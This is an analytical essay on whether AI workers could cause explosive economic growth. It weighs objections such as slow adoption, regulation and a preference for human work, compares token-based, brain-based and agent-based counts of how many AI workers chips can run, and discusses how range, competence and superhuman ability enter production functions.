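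Some of Clancy's other examples are limits on time rather than tasks. Crops take a season to grow, diseases take time to progress, and people have only so many hours a day to watch films. An AI that could do everything a human can would still have to wait, so these examples are objections to the result even if the premises are true. Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once, for example by launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs together instead of one a year, and could replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy considers this speculative. On scarce materials, the post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* argues that people or AIs would redesign products around any shortage. That is a good answer for a rare metal, but it doesn't address delays such as the time crops take to grow.

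### Slow adoption

Firms are slow to change, so humans might keep a job long after AI could do it. To test this objection, Cunningham assumes that the gap between actual and potential output closes by about 3.5 per cent a year, which is a half-life of 20 years. He calls this a very conservative reading of the evidence on how technologies spread. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. He concludes that actual output will be well above twice its starting level by then and will roughly double every year afterwards.

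The arithmetic is correct. If output starts at 1, then after t years

actual output = (1/21) · 2^t + (20/21) · 2^(−t/20)

which is 2.3 after five years. The second term fades away, leaving output at one twenty-first of its potential. That seems like an enormous loss, but an economy that doubles every year grows by a factor of 21 in about 4.4 years. A half-life of 20 years therefore delays the economy by less than four and a half.

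However, potential output in Cunningham's own model does not double every year from the start. In the year-by-year table above, its annual growth was 26 per cent in the first year and did not pass 90 per cent until the tenth. The next table applies the lag to both paths and gives output as a multiple of its level before the lag begins. On the slower path, people invest out of actual output, so the lag also slows the growth of capital.

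| Year | Output if potential doubles yearly | Growth that year | Output on the slower path | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2% | 1.02 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 15% | 1.1 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 46% | 1.4 | 14% |
| 7 | 6.8 | 79% | 2.2 | 29% |
| 10 | 49 | 97% | 6.5 | 52% |

On the slower path, output takes between six and seven years to double, and growth first exceeds 30 per cent in the eighth year.

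The calculation is more open to objection in how it represents the lag. If firms close a fixed share of the gap each year, adoption speeds up without limit as the gap widens. In the tenth year of the faster path, the economy would have to add new production worth about 24 times its original output. Suppose instead that firms close 3.5 per cent of the gap each year, with the gap measured in doublings. Even if potential output doubles every year, growth then takes nearly fourteen years to reach 30 per cent, and the delay eventually grows to about 29 years. Slow adoption could therefore postpone the result for a generation, but could prevent it only if adoption kept getting slower relative to what AI could do.

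Clancy argues that it might, because the products of industries that adopt AI quickly become cheaper and those industries shrink as a share of GDP, so the slowest adopters increasingly determine overall growth. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines spread slowly because firms had to make many expensive changes at once to use them, and that AI able to do whatever a human does would require fewer. This reply is strong for the AI workers in Cunningham's scenario, which fit into existing jobs. It is weaker for AI that can do only part of a job, since someone then has to reorganise the rest.

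### Regulation

Governments could also forbid what AI makes possible. Clancy points out that much economic activity already needs permission. New drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning consent, and lawyers, doctors and plumbers need licences. He expects governments to adapt these rules eventually, but through slow democratic politics.

Cunningham replies that the rules would have to become tighter every year. To keep growth at 3 per cent while potential output doubled annually, governments would have to hold the economy to 3.6 per cent of its potential after five years and 0.13 per cent after ten. The rewards for evading the rules, or for leaving the country that imposed them, would be enormous. Clancy objects that such replies assume AI will be very powerful. That is a good objection to a forecast, but Cunningham is presenting a thought experiment in which powerful AI is a starting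 assumption.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three kinds of regulation: limits on large training runs, bans on AI in particular activities such as court cases, and intellectual property laws that restrict training data. Limits on training and data would make the first premise false by stopping AI from becoming able to do every task. Bans on particular uses are compatible with the premises. Unlike a cap on chips or data centres, none of these measures directly limits the number of AI workers.

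One of the main replies comes from *The Great Inflection?*, where Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60 per cent a year, so that hobbyists could afford today's largest training runs within ten years and only extreme surveillance could stop them. But a hobbyist who can train a model cannot run a hundred million copies of it, because that requires large data centres, which are hard to hide.

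Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government repealed the bans in the 1840s. This shows that a country can fail to keep a technology from its rivals, but not that it would fail to keep one out of its own economy. Besiroglu accepts that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy. He and Erdil still expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because a country that held back would lose military as well as economic strength. They put the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth at 10 to 33 per cent, the same range they give for land and energy.

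### A taste for human work

People might pay more for a human teacher or therapist even if they could not tell them from an AI. They still watch human chess players, although computers play better. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses this "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce.

Cunningham replies that this affects how much income goes to labour, while the output of everything else still doubles every year. He is right about the quantity of goods but not necessarily about GDP, which weights goods by their prices. If the elasticity of substitution between human-made and machine-made goods is below one, spending shifts towards human-made services as machine-made goods become cheaper. The supply of those services can't grow much, so GDP growth eventually falls towards zero even while factories keep doubling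 their output.

How soon this happens depends on the numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that GDP can rise at most by a factor of

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

where f is the share of tasks that people value only when a human does them, and σ is the elasticity. They consider 5 to 10 per cent a realistic share and 0.7 a realistic elasticity. GDP could then rise by a factor of between about 2,000 and 22,000, which allows 11 to 14 doublings. With a share of 25 per cent and an elasticity of one third, which they regard as pessimistic, GDP could rise only eightfold. Growth would average 30 per cent only if that rise took less than eight years.

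The shares and elasticities are informed guesses, but we have some evidence about how such preferences change. Cunningham notes that for 200 years people have been replacing the work of local tailors, musicians and furniture makers with factory clothes, recordings and catalogue furniture. Clancy answers that people still pay for live concerts and mostly prefer to learn in person. Both observations are consistent with a small human-only share, which would allow many years of very fast growth before GDP levelled off.

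### Which human an AI worker is equivalent to

Cunningham defines AGI as an AI that can do every task any human can do. It must therefore match the best surgeons and mathematicians, since some tasks can be done only by them, yet his arithmetic counts it as one ordinary member of the labour force. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* also sets a high standard, with an AGI that can do what "ambitious human adults" do, such as founding companies and doing research. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that an AI worker is as productive as the average American worker. They add that a developer could pick the best system for a given amount of compute and copy only that one, whereas employers have to hire from the whole range of human ability.

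An AI no better than the average worker would fail the first premise, because the average worker cannot perform brain surgery. A population of AI workers with the same mix of skills as the human workforce would satisfy it, and the arithmetic fits that case best. If every AI worker is as good as the best specialist in every field, Cunningham understates the early effects. The difference is small in efficiency units, since even a worker as productive as ten average ones moves the economy forward by only a little over three years. The difference could be much larger in research, if the best people have ideas that no number of average people would have.

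One objection comes from Cunningham, who used to argue when he worked at OpenAI that demand for online workers indicates what artificial labour is worth. Firms can already hire people overseas over the internet for very little, but they outsource only a small share of their work. It is hard to believe that output would explode if those workers became free.

He now thinks that quality, rather than remoteness, explains why cheap online labour is less valuable, because many other people work entirely online and earn high salaries. Low spending on such labour is also weak evidence about what would happen if it were free. If firms spend 1 per cent of their budgets on it, making it free saves them 1 per cent, and any further gain depends on uses that nobody has yet found worth paying for.

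The objection still applies to AI that resembles a cheap freelancer, able to complete short, well-specified jobs but not to take responsibility for a whole project. Firms can already hire more such workers than they want, so a hundred million more might add little. Cunningham's result applies to AI that could do every job, including the well-paid remote ones.

### Whether the result is a lower bound

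If AI workers also improve, it seems output can only be higher than Cunningham calculates. For a given number of workers this is true by definition, since better workers supply at least as much effective labour. The gain could be large. Chan and colleagues note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, better AI would add more than a calculation in efficiency units would show.

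But the number of workers may fall, because a better model may need more compute per copy and training the next model takes up chips that could run the current one. Developers would normally accept fewer workers only if they expected better ones to be worth more. Since they can keep running the old model, the calculation remains a lower bound on what the economy could produce.

Slow adoption, regulation and a preference for human work can all keep the economy's actual output below this level, and better AI might make some of these obstacles worse. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that if developers cannot make AI reliably do what people want, firms may not benefit from using it widely, and visible failures could lead governments to impose stricter rules. They think explosive growth might plausibly not happen if such problems left 25 per cent of tasks to humans and the elasticity of substitution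 between tasks were about one third.

For AI that falls short of AGI, Cunningham's calculation is closer to an upper bound. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling a large AI workforce adds 91 per cent to research output if AI can perform every task and 5 per cent if it can perform half of them.

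## Counting AI workers

Cunningham starts with 100 million AI workers, in effect counting each H100 chip as one worker, but there is no particular reason why a chip should equal a worker. Converting chips to workers means estimating how much work the chips can do in a day and dividing it by what one human does in a day. It is hard to find a unit of work that suits both. Most estimates use either arithmetic operations or tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and the two units give very different numbers of workers.

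### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could deploy using GPT-5, its leading model at the time. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day, using two methods.

One way to count AI workers starts from the hardware. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s and used roughly 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, for inference. Chips run well below their peak speed when serving a model. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 per cent of peak, which gives around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

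The other approach starts from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long, that came to 16 trillion tokens a day. If outside developers used a quarter as many, the total was 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

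That assumes a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, which may be far from true. GPT-5 needs many fewer tokens than a human would for translation, but it seems to need more for software. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a human an hour, so an eight-hour day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI could deploy 2.4 to 24 million AI workers.

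Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million AI workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and several hundred times the staff of frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. The world's working population is about a hundred times larger than 7 million. That many AI workers would therefore matter much more if they did AI research than if they were spread across the whole economy.

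The median works out to about 15 workers per H100 used for inference, and the interval runs from roughly 1 to 600. Cunningham's figure of one worker per chip is near the bottom of that range.

### Dividing by the human brain

Older estimates skip tokens and divide computing power by an estimate for the human brain, as Erdil and Besiroglu did when they priced an AI worker. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^20 a day. OpenAI's 10^25 daily operations would then support only about 100,000 workers, one seventieth of the token-based median. (Epoch AI describes the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

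Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about human working hours. The token method compares 24 hours of AI output with eight hours of human thought, whereas the brain method compares 24 hours of each. Using an eight-hour human day in the brain method triples its count to about 350,000.

The rest comes from how little arithmetic GPT-5 does. It performs roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second when running at human thinking speed, about eight tokens a second, compared with the estimate of a thousand trillion for the brain.

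| Method | One human working day equals | AI workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Human brain | 24 hours at 10^15 operations a second | 100,000 |

The token method is better for work that AI can already do, because at least one version of it uses the number of tokens a real model needed for real tasks. But nobody can measure how many tokens an AI would need for work that no AI can do yet. The brain method gives a guess for such work by assuming that an AI able to do everything a human can would need about as much computation as a human brain. If the remaining tasks need much larger models, the number of workers at the arrival of AGI could be closer to the brain-based figure. That figure is also uncertain, since estimating the brain's computation at 10^16 would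 cut it to a tenth.

### How the quality of AI affects the count

These counts are meant to hold quality fixed, but quality still affects them because a better model often needs fewer tokens for the same job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27 per cent of the questions correctly. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three.

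If prices reflect computing costs, the same chips could therefore do three times as much of this work, and a count based on tokens per task would triple. A count based on the speed of human thought would fall to about a third, because it treats every 240,000 tokens a day as one worker, and the chips would produce fewer tokens with the newer model, whose tokens cost more. When a model improves, the two counts that Epoch AI averaged can move in opposite directions.

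The count also includes only tasks that the model can do. GPT-5 has no meaningful token count for a task that it always fails, so the average excludes such tasks. When a better model starts to complete them, they enter the average. They are usually long and take many tokens, so an improvement in AI could reduce the measured number of workers.

The post *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* takes this possibility further by supposing that the first AI to match top human experts costs ten times as much per hour of work as they do. If the experts cost $300 an hour, a company with computing power worth $15 million an hour could run 5,000 copies of this AI at once. Since each copy can work about four hours for every hour a human works, the copies would replace 20,000 experts. Chan and colleagues estimate at least millions for a single frontier developer, but they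 assume that AI with expert-level research ability costs about as much to run as today's systems.

The difference probably would not last. The post estimates that if efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, 20,000 AI workers would become a million. By then, the company could also run a smaller number of AIs that were much better than any human expert.

A commenter on the post objects that "human equivalents" are misleading when AI is very good at some things and bad at others. The reply is that the number still works as a lower bound once AI is at least as good as humans at everything. GPT-5 was worse than humans at some things, so 7 million is not a lower bound on the number of people it could have replaced.

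### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A developer can also use the same chips to run fewer copies at higher speed. The best-known figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company would then be able to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power.

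Multiplying copies by speed gives 50 million human equivalents, before adjusting for AI also working at night. The forecast's detailed table implies a lower figure, 19 million, for the last quarter of 2027. It lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed by the same definition.

The exchange between copies and speed is far from one to one. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, along with stored data about the text that each copy is working on. If many copies share a chip, one reading of the weights serves all of them. Dean works through an example with 1,000 of the chips he expects in 2027 and a model of 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights):

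| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, 440 copies sharing it | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| One model across ten chips, 10 copies sharing it | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

Each copy becomes 30 times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of about 15. A developer would accept that loss only for work whose steps have to happen in order. Dean assumed that developers would choose an intermediate speed.

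Memory also limits how many copies can work on long documents or large programs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, which is more typical of a long session with a coding agent.

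If a working day takes 240,000 tokens, the first figure is equivalent to 7 billion workers and the second to 180 million. GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day of software work, and at that rate the second figure falls to between 5 and 54 million workers. The chips and the model are the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from what the AI is asked to do and how one counts a day's work.

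### Chips and prices in late 2026

Epoch AI's October 2025 inputs are now out of date. The most recent estimates of the chips each developer uses are for the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
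| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's total computing had risen 17-fold in two years, and about half of it went to inference in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* used forecasts of power capacity to project that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing would each grow roughly another fourfold during 2026.

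By the end of 2025, the world had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, slightly more than the 18 million Dean forecast. He expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, but Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the stock only triples each year, it will pass 100 million H100 equivalents around the middle of 2027, well before 2030, when Cunningham expects it to reach that level. But spending on AI hardware and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in that spending is not guaranteed after 2026.

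H100 equivalents may understate the growth in the number of AI workers, because they measure peak arithmetic speed and agents depend heavily on memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the first figure. It adds that the capacities are theoretical, and that a GB300 reached only about half of its predicted output in a test with a real model.

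Meanwhile, the cost of a fixed level of performance has been falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimated that AI's price was falling 13-fold a year.

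Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, neither of which changes how many workers a given chip can run. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can host them. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for the best-value open models. Hardware costs fell by 30 per cent a year, so better software accounts for a factor of 3.2 a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8). Tadepalli uses this factor as his main measure of efficiency.

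The estimate comes from only 35 prices and depends on which models are in the sample. If the sample includes all open models, not just those that were the best value when they appeared, the factor drops to 0.85, which would mean no progress. The restricted sample makes more sense here, since a developer that wanted as many workers as possible would choose the best-value model, but the exact figure still deserves little confidence.

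These inputs allow a rough update of the OpenAI estimate. If OpenAI quadrupled its chips in 2026 and still uses half of them for inference, it has about 3.5 million H100 equivalents for running models. At 15 workers per H100 equivalent, that is about 50 million workers. Fourteen months of software progress at 3.2 times a year would raise the number to about 200 million. The uncertainty interval for the rate of software progress gives a range of 85 to 475 million, which doesn't include Epoch AI's original uncertainty about how to convert tokens into workers.

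But those would be workers of GPT-5's quality, and developers mostly don't keep quality fixed. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A threefold rise would roughly cancel a fourfold increase in chips, while an 18-fold rise would leave OpenAI with far fewer, though much better, workers than a year earlier.

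Anyone who repeats the calculation must also decide which tokens to count. Google said in 2026 that it was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second, which would equal 430 million workers at 240,000 tokens per working day. But the figure very likely includes text that the models read, and if they read eight tokens for each one they write, the number of workers drops to 48 million. Agents make the problem worse, because more than 85 per cent of the tokens they use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, are stored text that they are rereading, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

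### Counting agents instead of tokens

A more recent approach avoids this problem by measuring how many agents a chip can run at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real sessions of coding agents and adds more agents until the system becomes too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, a slightly improved H100. If an agent counts as a worker, one worker per chip was a reasonable approximation for the older chips but is much too low for the newer ones.

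The newest count, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), uses this approach. Li and Bye use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so this is roughly 33 to 167 million agents running at a time.

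This estimate does not replace the one for OpenAI. It covers the whole industry, including some hardware that manufacturers have not yet built. It also counts only hours, so an agent that works ten times as fast as a human still counts as one agent, as does an agent that does every task badly.

Li and Bye calculate that if the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the number of agents would rise to 1.9 billion, and together they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Choosing the cheaper model multiplies the hours by 11 to 57. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI chips would take roughly two to three and a half years to grow that much.

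Customers may not be willing to pay for so much work. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices, the top-tier agents would have to bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that or prices fall, many of the agents that the chips could run will go unused.

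## What it means for an AI worker to be better

Li and Bye's count gives an agent that does every task badly the same weight as one that does every task well. Correcting for this requires a definition of "better", a word that writers on AI use in three senses. A better AI worker may have greater range (it does more kinds of task), greater competence (it does the same tasks more skilfully or reliably) or superhuman ability (it does things no human could). Each of these enters a production function differently.

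### Range, competence and superhuman ability

Range corresponds to the share of tasks that are automated, a, in Tadepalli's formula for research output, which also includes AI labour, X, and human labour. In April 2026 Anthropic published an example of AI taking on a new kind of task. Agents running its model Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the agents designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week, though the agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so those tasks remained in the human share.

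Competence multiplies X. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task has not changed, so the improvement raises X but not a. How much X rises is less clear, because nobody knows how long a human would need to make the code 52 times as fast.

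Doubling the competence of AI workers has the same effect as doubling their number. With ten units of AI labour, one unit of human labour and AI able to do half the tasks, either change raises research output by only 5 per cent. If AI instead learns to do 60 per cent of the tasks, output rises by 40 per cent. Greater competence adds more to output when AI can do a wider range of tasks.

Superhuman ability doesn't fit the formula, because X measures AI labour by the number of humans who could do the same work. If no number of humans could do it, X is undefined. The work also can't already be on the list of necessary tasks, because then research would have produced nothing before AI could do it. An economist could add a new task to the list, or treat the result as a direct increase in A, the stock of ideas. A possible recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture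 about prime numbers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge completed the proof in November 2026. No human had proved the conjecture alone, but that doesn't show that none ever could.

### Better work on a familiar task

Economists disagree about whether doing an existing task better counts as an improvement in capability or in efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, defines an efficiency improvement as doing about the same thing with less computing power, and a capability improvement as doing new things or doing old things more competently. Tadepalli counts only new tasks as capability and treats better work on a task that AI can already do as efficiency, which has the same effect as adding more AI workers.

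Tadepalli's reason is that he treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a single task, so doing the task outstandingly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a low price. He concedes that this brings back an assumption he criticises in older models, that enough poor work can replace good work. He finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

The terms vary even more than this. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses "capability" to mean productivity on a fixed set of automatable tasks, which is almost exactly what Tadepalli calls "efficiency".

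Suppose a coding model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the steps of a job, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its successor costs the same per attempt and makes half as many mistakes.

| Steps in the job | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds | Correct jobs per dollar | Eth and Davidson | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5% more | Capability | Efficiency |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 65% more | Capability | Capability |
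| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 12 times as many | Capability | Not counted |

Eth and Davidson's convention treats every row as a gain in capability. Under Tadepalli's, the three rows have different results if AI "can do" a job when it succeeds at least half the time, which is the threshold in his data. AI could already do the ten-step job, so the new model supplies 5 per cent more AI labour for it. AI can now do the hundred-step job for the first time. The new model is still below the threshold on the longest job, although it completes that job twelve times as often.

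Halving the errors also doubles the length of job the model can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138. Even a pure improvement in reliability therefore widens the range of tasks the model can do, so it falls on both sides of Tadepalli's boundary. The table also leaves out the people who find and repair failed jobs. Halving the errors cuts failures on ten-step jobs by about half, which may save a firm more than the extra 5 per cent of output is worth.

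The developer could also have shrunk the new model until it made as many mistakes as the old one, then sold it for less. Eth and Davidson would then have called the same discovery an efficiency improvement. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy for this kind of reason, and mention that with GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI mostly used the gain to lower costs.

Tadepalli's main measure of efficiency, from Gundlach and colleagues, is the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed test score. If the new coding model costs as much as the old one, reaching the old score is no cheaper than before, and the measure shows no progress. It therefore misses some of the improvements that his definition includes. Eth and Davidson think that capability gains, which they define broadly, may have contributed more to AI progress than efficiency gains. If so, and if many of those gains were better work on familiar tasks, Tadepalli's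 estimate of efficiency is too low.

### What current measures capture

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

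The time horizon mixes range with competence. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. It seems to have lacked the range for the tasks it always failed and the reliability for those it sometimes failed. Progress on either could lengthen the horizon.

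METR's current public figures use a set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, which is almost too easy to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on the update's tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff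 found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This looks like a limit on the range of work models can do that a horizon measured on coding tasks would not reveal.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an AI agent completes freelance projects that clients paid for at least as well as a human professional did. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A project that falls just short of the professional standard adds nothing to the score, so a moderate gain in competence can produce a large rise in the score. The index is probably the best available evidence on the objection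 about cheap online labour that Cunningham used to make, since it tests much the same kind of work. It is weaker evidence about jobs in which someone has to work out what the client needs.

A third measure is based on work that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for running models.

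These rates also combine range and competence, and they depend on which tasks people give the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rates understate progress if researchers now delegate harder problems, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

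A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours is hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a week. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents reach that level on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. The rest probably arises because real work is messier than METR's standard tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

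None of these measures can detect superhuman ability. The time horizon and OpenAI's rates sort tasks by how long a human takes, and a task that no human can finish has no such time. The Remote Labor Index gives a brilliant result the same credit as an acceptable one.

### Whether more intelligence is worth much

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues that a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. His reason, in the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, is that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck".

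To support this, Chollet notes that billions of people have lived and no single one has designed an intelligence greater than their own (reproduced in Mind Matters, 2018). In an interview (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*), he accepts that a system can improve itself, but says that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

In production-function terms, Chollet is saying that intelligence and surroundings have a low elasticity of substitution, so the surroundings limit output much as checking did in the newsletter example.

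Cunningham's reply, that his thought experiment changes only the number of workers, does not answer Chollet's essay. If a shortage of equipment or data holds back a brilliant researcher, it will hold back a million ordinary ones too. But Chollet counts other minds and their shared culture as part of the surroundings, and a large population of AI workers would add to both. They could also build some of the missing equipment. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger against the idea of one very intelligent AI than against that of a very large number of AI workers.

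The historical observation has the same limitation, because it concerns one brain working alone, and AI researchers have never worked that way. How much the surroundings matter also varies by field. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need no new laboratory, but a cancer drug still has to go through trials.

According to Cunningham, Cowen argues that the value of human intelligence is limited because IQ predicts wages only loosely. This would be strong evidence if wages measured everything a worker contributes. For most jobs they may come close, but they miss most of the value of a discovery, because other people can use an idea without paying whoever had it. The evidence also comes from comparing people who are fairly similar. Anthropic notes that in two years its models went from completing tasks that take a person about four minutes to completing tasks that take 12 hours, a much larger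 difference than an employer would find among applicants for the same job.

Surveys of people who use AI at work provide some more direct evidence. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Both answers are opinions, and neither separates the quality of the agents from their number, since more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October.

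### The economics of AI genius

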